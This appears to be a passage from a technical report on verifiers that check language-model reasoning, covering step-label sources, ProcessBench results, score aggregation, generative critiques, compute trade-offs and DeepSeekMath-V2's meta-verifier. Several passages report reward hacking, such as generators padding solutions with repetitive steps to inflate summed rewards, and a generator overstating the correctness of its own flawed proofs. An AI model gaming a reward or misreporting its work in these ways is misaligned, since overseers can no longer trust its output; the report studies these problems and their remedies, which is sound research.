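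A verifier that judges only correctness can be very useful if the generator keeps making progress. If each new step has a 20% chance of being right, five steps in a row are right 0.03% of the time. Now suppose a verifier checks each proposed step, accepting every right one and 2% of the wrong ones, and the generator tries again after each rejection. An accepted step is then right with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02), or 93%, and the whole chain is right 68% of the time. Balcan and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. As with best-of-N, wrongly rejecting a step often only means another attempt, whereas the system may build on a wrong step that the verifier accepts. Their definition of correctness doesn't require a step to make progress, which they note matters more for a proof than for checking that no action in a plan is unsafe.

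In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) use separate verifiers for correctness and the chance of success. The correctness verifier is a 7-billion-parameter process verifier that Zhang and colleagues released, used unchanged. For the chance of success, they train the last few layers of a copy of that verifier to predict the share of ten continuations that reach the right answer. They then use the scores to steer a small generator on five sets of questions covering mathematics, science, common sense and logic.

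| Method | Correctness only | Chance of success only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 46.0% | 58.7% | 53.6% |
| Sampling with acceptance, then majority vote | 61.8% | 62.4% | 63.1% |

Beam search extends only the partial chains with the highest scores. With correctness scores alone, it did worse than a single unguided chain, which averaged 47.9%. According to Fadeeva and colleagues, steps that are plausible but make no progress, such as restating the problem, can get high correctness scores. The search also generated about 19,800 tokens per question with correctness scores, compared with 12,300 with the other score. Unfamiliar subjects explain part of the poor result, because on MATH the same search scored 77.4%, compared with 70.6% for a single chain.

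The second row shows the paper's own method, which proposes up to five candidates for each step, accepts each with a probability that rises with its scores, and takes a majority vote over five finished chains. Using both scores worked best there, but it beat using the chance of success alone by less than a point. The case for keeping the two properties separate is therefore weaker for finding answers than for judging advice, where an engineer wants to know whether step 2 is right regardless of how often a model would recover from it.

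### Labels from a language model

A general language model can also label the steps. Zhang and colleagues prompted a 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to analyse each step, explain any mistake and stop at the first one. This method needs one critique per chain and no answer key, but when the labelling model misses a mistake, the verifier is trained on a wrong label.

Zhang and colleagues had already labelled the same 860,000 chains with rollouts, so they combined those labels with the language model's by consensus filtering, keeping a chain only if both sets of labels put the first error at the same step. About 40% of the chains remained. A verifier trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on the language model's labels for the full set, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. With the labels from the table, the filter would discard chains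 B and C if the language model correctly marked step 2, because the rollout labels put the error at step 4 in B and show none in C. The filter discards mislabelled chains instead of correcting their labels, so it probably removes many chains with right answers and flawed reasoning.

Before filtering, hard and soft rollout labels gave similar results, but afterwards hard labels were clearly better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that soft labels make it harder for the verifier to learn to tell correct steps from incorrect ones, since many correct steps get a label below 1. Eight continuations also give only a rough estimate of the true share that would reach the correct answer.

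### Labels from rules and formal tools

In some fields, the rules for each step are explicit enough that a program can check whether the step follows them. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, apply this to assessing bias in medical studies, where guidelines define the criteria and the decision path from them to a rating. During training, a fixed program checks the generator's intermediate decisions and rewards it based on them. The trained models scored up to 20% higher on F1 than the best existing models and 6.5% higher than models rewarded only for the final rating. Their step-level decisions also agreed much better with their final ratings.

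The program in this case is an exact checker that rewards the generator directly, so nobody needs to train a verifier. Exact tools can also produce labels for a verifier that later works without them. *VeriBound* (2026) studies how well process verifiers trained with formal verification tools generalise, building on work by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues from 2025. (Labels from planning problems come up again where the report turns to unfamiliar subjects.)

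As with any exact checker, the labels cover only what somebody has specified. For the cable question, a program could easily confirm that 16 A through 30 m of the thinner conductor gives a drop of 3.6 V. It would pass step 3 of chain B, but it would catch the error in step 2 only if somebody had written a rule about the return conductor.

### What ProcessBench found

*ProcessBench* is a benchmark for comparing how well these verifiers find errors. Zheng and colleagues used 400 solutions to problems from GSM8K and 1,000 solutions to problems from each of MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the last two of which are olympiad-level sets. Half the solutions in each group reach the right answer. A language model divided the solutions into steps of similar size, and human experts then looked for the first error. A solution stayed in the benchmark only if three experts, out of at most five, agreed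 on where the first error was or that there was none.

The process verifiers of 2024 did poorly, especially on problems harder than their training problems. Skywork-PRM-7B, one of the better ones, had a first-error F1 of 70.8% on GSM8K but 21.0% on Omni-MATH. Zhang and colleagues then used the benchmark to compare sources of labels, training 7-billion-parameter verifiers from the same starting model. They separately measured best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over seven problem sets, where majority voting reached 66.2%.

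| Source of labels | Best-of-8 | First-error F1, GSM8K | First-error F1, Omni-MATH | First-error F1, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, 860,000 chains | 65.9% | 74.0% | 19.8% | 40.1% |
| Language model, same chains | 65.3% | 60.9% | 36.1% | 46.5% |
| People (PRM800K) | 64.9% | 68.2% | 44.3% | 56.5% |
| Rollouts and language model, filtered | 67.6% | 82.4% | 66.3% | 73.5% |

The first three rows rank in opposite orders on best-of-8 and on average F1. The best-of-8 differences are small, but the differences in error detection are not. The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in their labels. The verifier trained on human labels did better than both of them on the olympiad problems, even though its labels cover different chains and only MATH problems.

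On Omni-MATH, the verifier trained on rollouts found the first error in only 12.1% of flawed chains and raised a false alarm on 45.6% of sound ones. These failures match the two kinds of error in its labels. For example, many continuations from sound steps fail on hard problems, so those steps can be labelled as wrong. The verifier trained on the language model's labels raised a false alarm on only 4.6% of sound chains but found the first error in just 22.3% of flawed ones.

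Best-of-8 can hide such weaknesses because it counts choosing a chain like C as a success, since its final answer is correct. Omni-MATH has 259 such chains. A verifier trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data identified the wrong step in 1.2% of them, and one trained on PRM800K did so in 28.2%. The filtered version reached 56.0%, and a 72-billion-parameter version reached 64.5%.

An outcome verifier the same size as the largest process verifier was almost as good at picking answers but much worse at locating mistakes. Its best-of-8 accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 69.3% for the process verifier, and its average first-error F1 was 38.9%, compared with 78.3%.

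The filtered verifiers also beat one prompted judge, GPT-4o, which had an average F1 of 61.9%. But another, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, reached 87.9% without any training as a verifier. These figures are from January 2025, and both generators and judges have improved greatly since then.

### From step scores to one score

The table compares four common rules for combining step scores on chains of 4 and 20 steps. Every step scores 0.95, except for one early step in each flawed chain, which scores 0.20.

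| Chain | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, sound | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 steps, one flawed | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 20 steps, sound | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20 steps, one flawed | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The mean hides a single error in a long chain, since the flawed 20-step chain scores 0.91. The product penalizes long chains, which can even reverse a ranking. If the flawed step in the short chain scored 0.50 instead of 0.20, that chain's product would be 0.43, and the system would prefer it to the sound long chain. The minimum avoids both problems and treats an argument as only as strong as its "weakest link", as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) puts it. However, because the minimum uses only one score, one correct step scored too low is enough to give a sound chain a low score, and this is more likely in longer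 chains.

Multiplying the scores makes sense if each one is the chance that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, because the product is then the chance that the whole chain is correct. A verifier trained only up to the first mistake estimates these chances, but one trained on rollouts does not. Its scores on a sound chain might be 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, rising as the answer gets closer, and multiplying them gives 0.30 for a chain that is certain to succeed. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last score for such verifiers. This makes sense for choosing answers, but the verifier then works much like an outcome verifier and gives chain C full marks.

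Other results support Lee and colleagues' finding that the choice matters little in practice. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Zhang and colleagues' filtered 7-billion-parameter verifier got 67.6% with the product, 67.1% with the minimum and 66.1% with the last step. Zhang and colleagues' recommendation for rollout-trained verifiers holds for only some of the models in their results. The original *Math-Shepherd* verifier, for example, did slightly better with the minimum than with the last step.

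### Step scores as a training reward

Step scores can be used as a reward for training a generator. They give feedback along the way, while an outcome reward arrives only at the end and doesn't show which step helped. However, DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from January 2025, learned to reason mainly from rule-based checks of final answers. Its developers had tried process verifiers but left them out for three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, machine-made step labels may be unreliable, and human ones are too expensive at scale. Third, the generator learns to exploit a learned verifier (reward hacking), and retraining the verifier to prevent this complicates the process. The developers still considered process verifiers good at ranking finished answers.

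*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the process reward as the sum of the step scores, which lets the generator hack the reward by padding its solution. Five good steps scored 0.95 each total 4.75, while fifty repetitive steps with the same score total 47.5. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that learned step scores can be biased or miscalibrated, whereas a trustworthy check of the final answer is hard to exploit.

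Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, try to solve this with what they call conditional reward modelling. Their verifier estimates h(t), the probability that the chain goes wrong at step t given that it hasn't done so before. "Going wrong" means reaching a point from which the chain can no longer arrive at the right answer. The probability of success after T steps is then

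S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). The rewards add up to log S(T), so they are tied to the outcome. No reward is above zero, which means that extra steps can't raise the total. With h = 0.05 at every step, five steps earn −0.26 and fifty earn −2.56.

The verifier learns from the *Math-Shepherd* data. For chains with a right answer, training raises S(T). For the others, it lowers S(T) and also raises the estimated probability that the chain went wrong at the labelled step. With training on these step labels, best-of-N accuracy on MATH500 rose from 53.0% with 8 chains to 56.6% with 128, whereas without it accuracy fell from 47.0% to 38.2%. Training with only a tenth of the step labels gave much of the gain.

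Zhang, Shan and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter generator with different rewards and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward during training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Mean of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 76.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Ordinary process verifier | 71.6% | 10.0% | 37% |
| Conditional verifier | 77.8% | 43.3% | 49% |
| Conditional verifier and answer check | 80.4% | 33.3% | 50% |

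With the ordinary process verifier, the reward climbed quickly while the generator's output became long and repetitive and its accuracy fell. The conditional verifier avoided this and beat the answer check on all six test sets. Some of the margins are uncertain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 30.0% to 43.3% is four more correct answers, and adding the answer check cut that gain to one. Still, the results weaken the claim that a learned process reward must lead to reward hacking.

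They don't remove the objection about labels, because the verifier's training data still comes from problems with answer keys, and rollouts determine where the errors in that data are. Chain C has a right answer, so training would lower h at every step, including step 2. The conditional verifier is therefore best understood as a predictor of success with a well-designed reward, and its results are little evidence of whether it would catch a flawed step in a chain that reaches a right answer.

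Other recent work rewards only what a program can check, instead of using learned step scores. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) checks intermediate products one by one, without judging the surrounding reasoning, and adds the results to an outcome reward with an adjustable weight. A product that passes its check earns its reward even if the generator never submits a valid final answer. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) first teaches the generator a fixed format so a program can extract each claim and compare it with known values. The generator then earns rewards for correct claims and for the right final answer, and the weights on the different kinds of claim adjust to its current performance.

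## Generative verifiers: writing a critique before the verdict

A discriminative verifier scores a reasoning chain in one pass and cannot write intermediate steps of its own. Language models answer hard questions better when they write such steps, so a generative verifier writes a critique before giving its verdict.

### Judging as text prediction

Developers train language models to predict the next token of a text. Judging fits this format if the text contains the question, the chain, a critique, the words "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and finally "Yes" or "No". The ordinary loss for text then has two parts:

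loss = −log P(critique | question, chain) − log P(verdict | question, chain, critique)

Without a critique, only the second part remains, which is almost the same as the cross-entropy loss of an outcome verifier. Consistent with this, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative Verifiers* that text prediction alone made little difference. A verifier that only wrote "Yes" or "No" did about as well as a discriminative one, or slightly better.

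As before, the score compares the probabilities of the two words, and the system usually averages it over K critiques:

score = (1/K) Σ P_k(Yes) / (P_k(Yes) + P_k(No)), for k = 1 to K

P_k is the probability after critique k. Some papers use P(Yes) alone, which gives nearly the same number because the two words account for almost all the probability. The table shows four invented critiques of chain B, which omits the return conductor and arrives at the thinner cable.

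| Critique of chain B | P(Yes) | P(No) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that the current returns through a second conductor | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Checks only the arithmetic and finds no mistake | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Points out the missing conductor in other words | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Miscalculates 3% of 230 V as 3.45 V and rejects the drop of 3.6 V | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

The average is 0.28, so the verifier rejects chain B, although the second critique alone would have given it 0.95.

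Averaging helps only if most critiques reach the right verdict. Suppose each critique of a flawed chain has an independent 60% chance of rejecting it. A majority of nine critiques then rejects it 73% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority rejects it only 27% of the time, which is worse than a single critique. So if the verifier usually overlooks return conductors, more critiques will make it more consistent but not more accurate.

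### Training on filtered critiques

Few human-written critiques exist, so developers have a language model write them and train the verifier to imitate the ones that pass a check. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, describe a typical procedure:

1. The generator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, writes four chains for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH.
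2. A stronger model, GPT-4o, writes four critiques of each chain, with the worked solution from the dataset in front of it.
3. A program compares each critique's verdict with the chain's outcome label and discards the critique if they differ. This applies consensus filtering to critiques.
4. The researchers balance the remaining critiques so that half end in "Yes" and half in "No".
5. They fine-tune a copy of the generator on these critiques, without showing it the worked solutions.

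The critiques don't have to come from a stronger model. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro to write both the chains and the critiques, and gave it a reference solution for the critiques to make errors easier to find. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on critiques written with a reference reached 91.7% in best-of-N, compared with 87.8% for one trained on critiques written without one. However, the reference could be any machine-written chain with the right final answer. For the cable question, it could have been chain C, which also leaves out the return conductor.

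They also found that training on several critiques per chain worked better than training on one. They suspect this keeps the verifier from overfitting to the errors in any single critique.

### What the filter lets through

The filter checks the verdict and not the critique. The fourth critique in the table gives a false reason, but it would pass because chain B is wrong and the verdict is "No". The verifier would then learn to reproduce the false calculation along with the verdict.

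A critique's verdict can match the label by chance, just as a guess on a two-option question can be labelled correct. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues say this is why critiques the model writes without a reference are often still poor after filtering.

Their trained verifier also produced a correct verdict with a confused critique. In one problem, scoops of ice cream cost $1.50 each, every two come with a free one, and the question is how many Erin should buy with $6. The chain's answer is three. The critique correctly rejects this, since $6 pays for four scoops, but it then counts six scoops in total, including the free ones, and gives the answer as four.

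*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that such cases are common when a model chooses the better of two responses. Models frequently made the right choice but gave a flawed critique, whereas on MATH500 they rarely reached a right answer by invalid reasoning. The paper's explanation is that a mathematics problem has many possible answers, so a guess is seldom right. The paper measures the quality of critiques by their similarity to human ones, so it may count some valid critiques as flawed. Models rarely gave a wrong verdict after a good critique, so the filter probably discards few good critiques.

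Step labels make the filter stricter. A critique of chain B then passes only if it approves step 1 and rejects step 2, which is harder to do by guessing. It can still reject step 2 for a false reason, and a critique that approves every step without checking passes whenever the chain is sound. Requiring agreement on every step also removes more long chains than short ones, which matters for the comparison of the four designs.

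*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) and *Judging the Justification* (2026) respond to the problem by training on the quality of the reasons as well as the verdict. (The next section covers such methods, including those that use reinforcement learning.)

### Critiques of whole chains

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues first tested their method under ideal conditions, using a program to write error-free critiques for training. The tasks were to join the last letters of several words and to sort words alphabetically. The 2-billion-parameter verifier was trained on lists of two to four words, and it chose answers for lists of five or six words nearly as well as a perfect verifier. Best-of-N raised the share of problems solved to 45.3%, from 5.0% with a single reasoning chain.

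The GSM8K training data contained about 7,200 problems, with up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect reasoning chains for each, and machine-written critiques. A 9-billion-parameter verifier raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73.0% to 93.4%. It also raised accuracy from 28.0% to 44.6% on the harder MATH500 problems, which were not in its training data.

These figures compare best-of-N with a single chain, so they include the benefit of choosing among many chains. The table shows what the critiques add by comparing the generative verifier with a discriminative outcome verifier on the same chains. It gives best-of-32 results on mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam set. Both verifiers were trained only on grade-school problems, and the generative one averaged its scores over 32 critiques of each chain.

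| Questions | One chain | Discriminative verifier | Generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from sampling 32 chains and selecting among them with any trained verifier. The critiques add 0.5 to 3.5 points, and more on the harder subjects. On MATH500, the generative verifier needed only about five chains to match the discriminative verifier's result with 32, but this count excludes the compute used to generate the critiques.

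The trained verifiers also selected better answers than Gemini 1.0 Pro did when prompted to judge them, even though Gemini was the more capable model and had written the verifiers' training critiques. One likely reason is that Gemini had a reference solution when it wrote the critiques but not when it judged answers. Adding some correct solutions to the training data for the verifiers to imitate improved them further, but adding too many solutions made their judging worse.

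One published example is a word problem in which Tim replaces a $60 cable subscription with Netflix at $10 and a bundle of two other services, normally $10 each, at 20% off. The solution being checked prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16 because it counts only one of the two services. The discriminative verifier gave the solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier recalculated the bundle price and gave the solution 0.0015. This example was chosen to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often critiques catch such errors.

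### Critiques of each step from few labels

A generative verifier can also judge step by step. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied how few step labels this requires. They had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write critiques of chains from PRM800K. They kept critiques that gave a readable verdict on each step, agreed with all the human step labels and were no longer than 4,096 tokens. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which cover about 8,000 step labels.

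They then fine-tuned four reasoning models on these critiques and called the results ThinkPRM. Training the largest took four and a half hours on a single graphics processor. The table shows each model's F1 score for whole-chain verdicts on the Omni-MATH problems in *ProcessBench*, before and after training. These scores are not comparable with the first-error F1 scores in the previous section. Random guessing scores 32.7%.

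| Starting model | F1 as prompted judge | F1 after training | Unusable outputs before | Unusable outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 5.4% | 75.7% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 45.7% | 74.0% | 20.9% | 1.4% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 67.8% | 85.7% | 18.6% | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 55.5% | 73.2% | 10.9% | 7.9% |

Some of the gain from training comes from the models giving a usable verdict at all. Before training, they often repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens, or solved the problem from scratch instead of judging the chain. Khalifa and colleagues also raised the untrained 14-billion-parameter model's F1 from 67.8% to 76.6% by changing the prompt to ask for the first wrong step before the overall verdict. That halved the advantage of training for this model, from about 18 points to 9.

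The main baseline was a discriminative process verifier built from the same starting model and trained on all 712,000 step labels in PRM800K. ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 points of F1 on *ProcessBench* with about 1% of the labels, but ThinkPRM also learned from text written by a larger reasoning model. The result shows that a good reasoning model needs few human labels to become a verifier, but not that 8,000 labels would be enough without such a model.

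Filter quality mattered more than the amount of data. In a larger experiment, filtering by step labels left 65,000 critiques, while filtering only by the final verdict left 128,000. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained on the smaller set guided a generator to clearly better answers on MATH500 than one trained on the larger set.

Khalifa and colleagues describe two weaknesses that affect how to interpret the verifier's output. Scores tend to lie close to 0 or 1, so a score of 0.98 doesn't mean that the chain has a 98% chance of being right. The verifier is also more likely to reject a step if it has already rejected an earlier one. If it wrongly rejects step 1 of chain A, its rejections of steps 2 to 5 are not independent evidence of errors.

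### Critiques with code

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added calculations to the critiques. For each step, the verifier writes an analysis and then a short Python program to check the step. The system runs the program and adds its output to the text before the verifier writes "Yes" or "No". For step 2 of chain B, a program could multiply 16 A by the resistance of 60 m of conductor and get 7.1 V. But it would use 60 m only if the verifier had already included the return conductor in its analysis. Otherwise, it would use 30 m and confirm the wrong figure.

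The training data started from rollouts on MATH problems, with a change that corrects one of their typical errors. Instead of calling a step correct if any continuation reaches the right answer, Zhao and colleagues compare the success rates after and before the step:

relative progress = success rate after the step / success rate before the step

A step counts as correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. In the rollout table for the cable question, the success rate fell from 0.75 after step 1 to 0.125 after step 2, a ratio of 0.17. Step 2 is therefore labeled "wrong" in chains B and C, although its hard label was "correct". The change raised the finished verifier's first-error F1 from 73.2% to 75.2%.

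QwQ-32B then wrote an analysis and a program for every step. If any of its verdicts disagreed with the labels from the rollouts, Zhao and colleagues discarded the whole chain. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples. The table shows average first-error F1 on *ProcessBench*.

| Verifier or judge | One critique | Eight critiques |
|---|---|---|
| GenPRM, 1.5 billion parameters | 57.3% | 63.4% |
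| GenPRM, 7 billion | 75.2% | 80.5% |
| GenPRM, 32 billion | 77.6% | 82.6% |
| QwQ-32B as prompted judge | 83.7% | – |

With eight critiques, the 7-billion-parameter version of GenPRM beat the previous section's 72-billion-parameter discriminative verifier, which scored 78.3%. Its advantage over earlier process verifiers came mainly from finding more of the flawed steps. But QwQ-32B, which wrote the critiques GenPRM was trained to imitate, did better as a prompted judge than any version of GenPRM, though a smaller version came close.

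Unlike a bare score, a critique can also help the generator revise its answer. Zhao and colleagues gave generators GenPRM's critiques of steps it had rejected and let them try again. After three rounds, accuracy had improved 3.4 times as much as with critiques from the model GenPRM was trained from.

### The gain from writing and the gain from sampling

The GenPRM results separate the effect of writing a critique from the effect of sampling several. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on the same data to write only "Yes" or "No" for each step, and it scored 60.0%. Writing one critique with code raises the score by 15.2 points, to 75.2%. Averaging eight critiques adds another 5.3 points, for a score of 80.5%, but takes eight times as much compute as writing one.

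The 15.2-point gap is between verifiers trained on the same small dataset. The filtered discriminative verifier of Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, also with 7 billion parameters, scored 73.5% after training on about 344,000 examples. GenPRM scores only 1.7 points higher with one critique. Much of the benefit of writing a critique may therefore be that the verifier needs less training data.

Most of the gain from critiques comes from reasoning in words. With eight samples per step, the full version scored 80.5%, and 79.3% when it wrote only the analysis. A version trained to write programs without an analysis scored 69.6%. These tests covered only mathematics, and running code may help more with engineering questions that need long calculations.

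The benefit of sampling more critiques soon levels off. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues found that averaging just two critiques already beat using the single most likely one on GSM8K. In best-of-N tests on MATH500, ThinkPRM improved with four critiques per chain, but eight were hardly better than four. Khalifa and colleagues also had the verifier recheck its own critique, with prompts such as "Did I miss something?". For the same number of tokens, this worked about as well as sampling separate critiques, or slightly worse.

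### When more answers beat more checking

Critiques cost computation that the system could instead spend on more chains for a majority vote. Many comparisons ignore this by giving both methods the same number of chains. Singhi and colleagues gave them the same amount of computation. If the generator writes S chains, the verifier writes V critiques of each, and a critique is λ times as long as a chain, the cost is

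C = S(1 + λV)

in units of one chain. The formula assumes that generator and verifier are the same size. Fine-tuned verifiers wrote critiques about twice as long as the chains, so λ was 2. Checking 16 chains with 32 critiques each then costs 16 × 65 = 1,040 units, the same as a majority vote among 1,040 chains.

The fine-tuned Llama verifier matched majority vote with a quarter of the chains, but it needed 8 times as much computation to reach the same accuracy. It beat majority vote's best result by 3.8%, but that took 128 times as much computation. The other experiments showed the same pattern.

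| Generator and verifier | Problems | Compute to match voting | Best gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on MATH | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Llama 70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama 70B, prompted | GPQA-Diamond | Not given | 2.5% | 256× |
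| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

GPQA-Diamond contains difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The smaller gains are uncertain because the researchers used 64 problems from GPQA-Diamond and 128 from MATH, and 2.5% of 64 is less than two problems. The crossover points vary too much to give a general rule, but majority vote was better at low budgets in every case.

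Checking becomes worthwhile once more votes no longer help, which happened at around 128 chains for the Llama model on MATH. It helps most on hard problems, where the relative improvement reached 30%. The cable question shows why. Suppose 60% of chains omit the return conductor and choose 2.5 mm², and the other 40% correctly choose 4 mm². A majority vote is right 32% of the time with 5 chains but only about 2% of the time with 101. Sampling more chains makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote, but a good verifier can still pick a sound chain from the minority.

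The quality of the verifier also matters. A fine-tuned Llama verifier needed up to 16 times less computation than the same model used as a prompted judge to reach the same accuracy. In most cases a verifier still needed at least 32 critiques per chain to be competitive. Singhi and colleagues expect this number to fall as models get better at checking. Liu and colleagues report that models that reason better also judge better.

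When a larger budget is available, most of the increase should go to writing more chains. For the Llama verifier on MATH, the best numbers of chains and critiques grew as

S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39

so ten times the computation is best spent on about 3.7 times as many chains and 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

A small verifier could greatly reduce the compute needed for critiques. If an 8-billion-parameter verifier checked the chains of a 70-billion-parameter generator, 32 critiques, each twice as long as a chain, would take about as much compute as generating seven chains instead of 64. Singhi and colleagues didn't test such pairs, but Cobbe and colleagues had already found that a large generator with a small verifier worked better than the reverse.

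Majority vote also requires answers that a program can count, so it can't be used for open-ended advice, such as a wiring plan, however much compute is available. Someone checking one finished plan needs only the critiques, and each critique takes about as much compute as writing two chains.

Cheaper checking is possible too. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) argues for discriminative verifiers when computation is limited, because they leave more of the budget for sampling. Zhong, Li and colleagues, in *Solve-Detect-Verify*, keep the critiques but train a verifier that can switch between a quick check and a slower, more careful one. (Measured running times appear in the comparison of the four designs.)

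## Rewarding critiques that find real errors

A verifier trained on filtered critiques learns by imitation. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own critiques instead, and a reward for each one determines which kinds it will write more often. A reward that depends only on the verdict lets false reasons through, as consensus filtering does, so several recent methods reward the reasons too. (The section on verifiers that look up evidence covers a medical verifier trained by reinforcement learning.)

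### Rewarding a matching score

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to match. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a language model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them on three levels:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
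- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any errors it finds and gives a score s′. If the expert's score is s, the reward is

score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

as long as the critique follows the required format. Training samples a group of critiques of the same proof and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

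Critiques with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The reward is flawed because it ignores the errors the critique names. A verifier can invent an error in a flawed proof, give the right score and earn the full reward. The table applies the scheme to the four critiques of chain B from the previous section. An expert would score chain B 0.

| Critique of chain B | Score given | Score reward | Critique quality | Product |
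|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the missing conductor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Checks only the arithmetic, finds no error | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Names the missing conductor in other words | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Miscalculates the limit and rejects the chain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the score reward alone, the first, third and fourth critiques all have an advantage of 0.58, and the second has −1.73. Training therefore reinforces the miscalculation as strongly as the real finding.

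### The meta-verifier

The last two columns show the remedy. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians rate the verifier's critiques, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a meta-verifier to predict these ratings. It checks whether the errors named in a critique exist and whether they justify the score. A critique gets 0 if all the errors it names are false and 0.5 if only some are. The verifier's new reward is a product:

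reward = format reward × score reward × critique quality

In the example, the advantages become 1 for the two critiques that name the missing conductor and −1 for the other two. A product works better here than a sum because a good score cannot offset an invented error.

The second critique gets full marks for quality even though it misses the error. Under the rating instructions, a critique that names no errors counts as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. So the meta-verifier discourages inventing errors, but only the score reward discourages missing real ones.

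On held-out proofs, average critique quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier measured this rise, and its rating was also part of the training reward, so some of the gain could come from critiques that exploit its mistakes, as generators did with the weaker rubric grader described earlier. Since score accuracy did not fall, the verifier probably did not improve its ratings simply by no longer naming errors. The reasons it gave became more truthful, but it did not get better at telling good proofs from bad ones.

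### A loop between verifier and proof writer

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier's score as the reward for a generator that writes proofs. When they asked an earlier generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded honest self-assessment as well:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (score reward × critique quality)

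The second part applies to the generator's critique of its own proof. A fatally flawed proof gets a reward of 0.24 if the generator describes the errors accurately and 0 if it claims the proof is correct. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1.

As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs new labelled proofs to keep up. At first, mathematicians labelled them with the help of several machine-written critiques per proof. Checking a named error turned out to be easier than finding one, so the researchers automated the process:

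1. The verifier writes n critiques of each proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses every critique that reports an error m times, and a majority decides whether the critique is valid.
3. If at least k of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no critique reports a valid error, the proof gets a 1. In the remaining cases, the system discards the proof or passes it to an expert.

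Automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments. Sampling many critiques helps because an error that one critique finds 10% of the time will appear in at least one of 30 independent critiques 96% of the time. But if the verifier never finds an error, the solution containing it gets the label 1, and the next round trains the verifier to accept the error unless people or some other outside check correct the label.

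### Who graded the competition results

The finished model both writes and checks proofs. For the three competitions at the top of the table, it started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 critiques of each, then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds.

| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved, 83.3% of points | Mathematicians |
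| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved and one in part, 73.8% | Mathematicians |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12 solved, 118 of 120 points | Mathematicians |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | The team's own experts |
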